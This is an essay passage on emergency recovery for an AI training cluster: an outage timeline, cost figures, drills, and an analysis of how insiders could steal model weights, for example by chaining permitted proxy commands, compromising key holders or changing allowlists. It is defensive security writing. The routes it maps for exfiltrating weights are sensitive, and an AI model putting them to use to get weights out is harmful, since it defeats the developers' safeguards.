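Suppose the identity service keeps its database on the same storage as the training run. If the storage fails, the run stalls and nobody can log in. People tend to discover this mistake during an outage.

| Time | What happens | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The storage fails and an alarm calls the engineer | None |
| 02:10 | The engineer phones the security officer on duty from a printed list and opens the recovery login with a physical key; an alert goes out by a separate route | One |
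| 02:40 | Through a proxy with a fixed set of commands, the engineer reconnects the storage and restarts the identity service | One |
| 02:50 | Software compares the list of roles with the last approved copy; weight access stays closed until they match | None |
| 03:20 | Three of the eight key holders answer and reopen the key service, which locked itself when the storage failed | Three |
| 03:30 | The latest checkpoint fails its hash check, so the job loads the one before it and training resumes | One |

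The recovery login doesn't depend on the identity service, and the proxy saves its log locally until it can reach the log server. The comparison at 02:50 is modeled on a practice at Google, whose machines continually check their files against a central record of what should be there. Google repairs any difference, whether a mistake or an attack caused it.

The run was idle for 90 minutes, which costs about $18,400 on a cluster of Beam's size. Waiting for the key holders accounted for a third of that cost. Nobody read any weights. If the engineer had later needed to look at a damaged block, they would have had to make a new request and have someone from another team approve it.

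Suppose the engineer caused the fault to steal the model. The proxy has no command for copying checkpoints. If a bug let the engineer copy them anyway, the engineer could get at most 6.75 GB out in 90 minutes, and the files would be useless without the key. The engineer could add a second role to the identity records at 02:45, but the comparison five minutes later should find it. Even if it didn't, the new role would have no key shares.

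The engineer's best chance to take the weights comes after 03:20, when the key service is open and training machines can get keys automatically. An insider who could run unapproved code on one of those machines would no longer need the people who hold the key shares. The rule that only approved code may restart therefore protects the weights at least as much as the key shares do.

### Practise with the broken parts switched off

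Google learned in 2012 how an emergency path can fail through lack of use. An announcement sent thousands of employees to an internal password manager at once, and it collapsed. It had never failed in five years, and the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it. A restart needed a smart card from a safe, but the combination to a safe was in the password manager. Recovery eventually "required a power drill", as Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recall. (Someone had also put a card into the reader the wrong way round.)

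A useful drill would switch off the identity service, the paging system and the storage together on a test cluster, and have engineers who didn't build the emergency tools use them. Google warns that people under stress may be unable to use unfamiliar tools even when the tools work, so emergency commands should be as similar as possible to everyday ones. Key holders should also prove during the drill that they still have their shares, which the cryptographers' trustee could not do.

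Drills usually test whether people can get in, but drills for weights should also test whether the system keeps people out. Barrett and colleagues suggest listing what each kind of user should and shouldn't be able to do, then trying each action and comparing the results with the list. An engineer with the recovery login could try to read a dummy checkpoint, switch off the log and approve their own request, and every attempt should fail. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for preventing theft also calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. A tester could split a large dummy file across several sessions to check that the limit on outgoing data counts the total rather than resetting each session.

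### Who could still take the weights?

Enough dishonest people acting together can still take the weights. The design raises the number needed from one to two or three, depending on the route, and makes each of them leave a record. Three key holders are harder to bribe or threaten than two, and one of them may report the attempt. Choosing holders from different teams and countries would help a little.

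A faulty proxy could let one person do more than its designers intended. Commands that are harmless alone can be combined to export a file, for example if one copies it into a debugging folder and another sends that folder to a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI hardware has no defence against such combinations of permitted operations. The limit on outgoing data would slow the theft, but a small or well-compressed model might still be stolen. At Google, a security team runs the proxy for shell commands, so the engineers who use it can't quietly add a command for themselves.

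The hardest people to guard against are those who run the emergency system. One administrator may be able to add a program to the list that receives keys automatically, and another to replace the device that limits outgoing data. Each of these changes should require two people and set off an alert that neither can suppress. Different teams should also run the key service, the data limit and the log, so that controlling one of them isn't enough to take the weights. A large developer has the staff for this separation. At a company where the same two engineers look after all three, any second person the rules require will nearly always be the same colleague.
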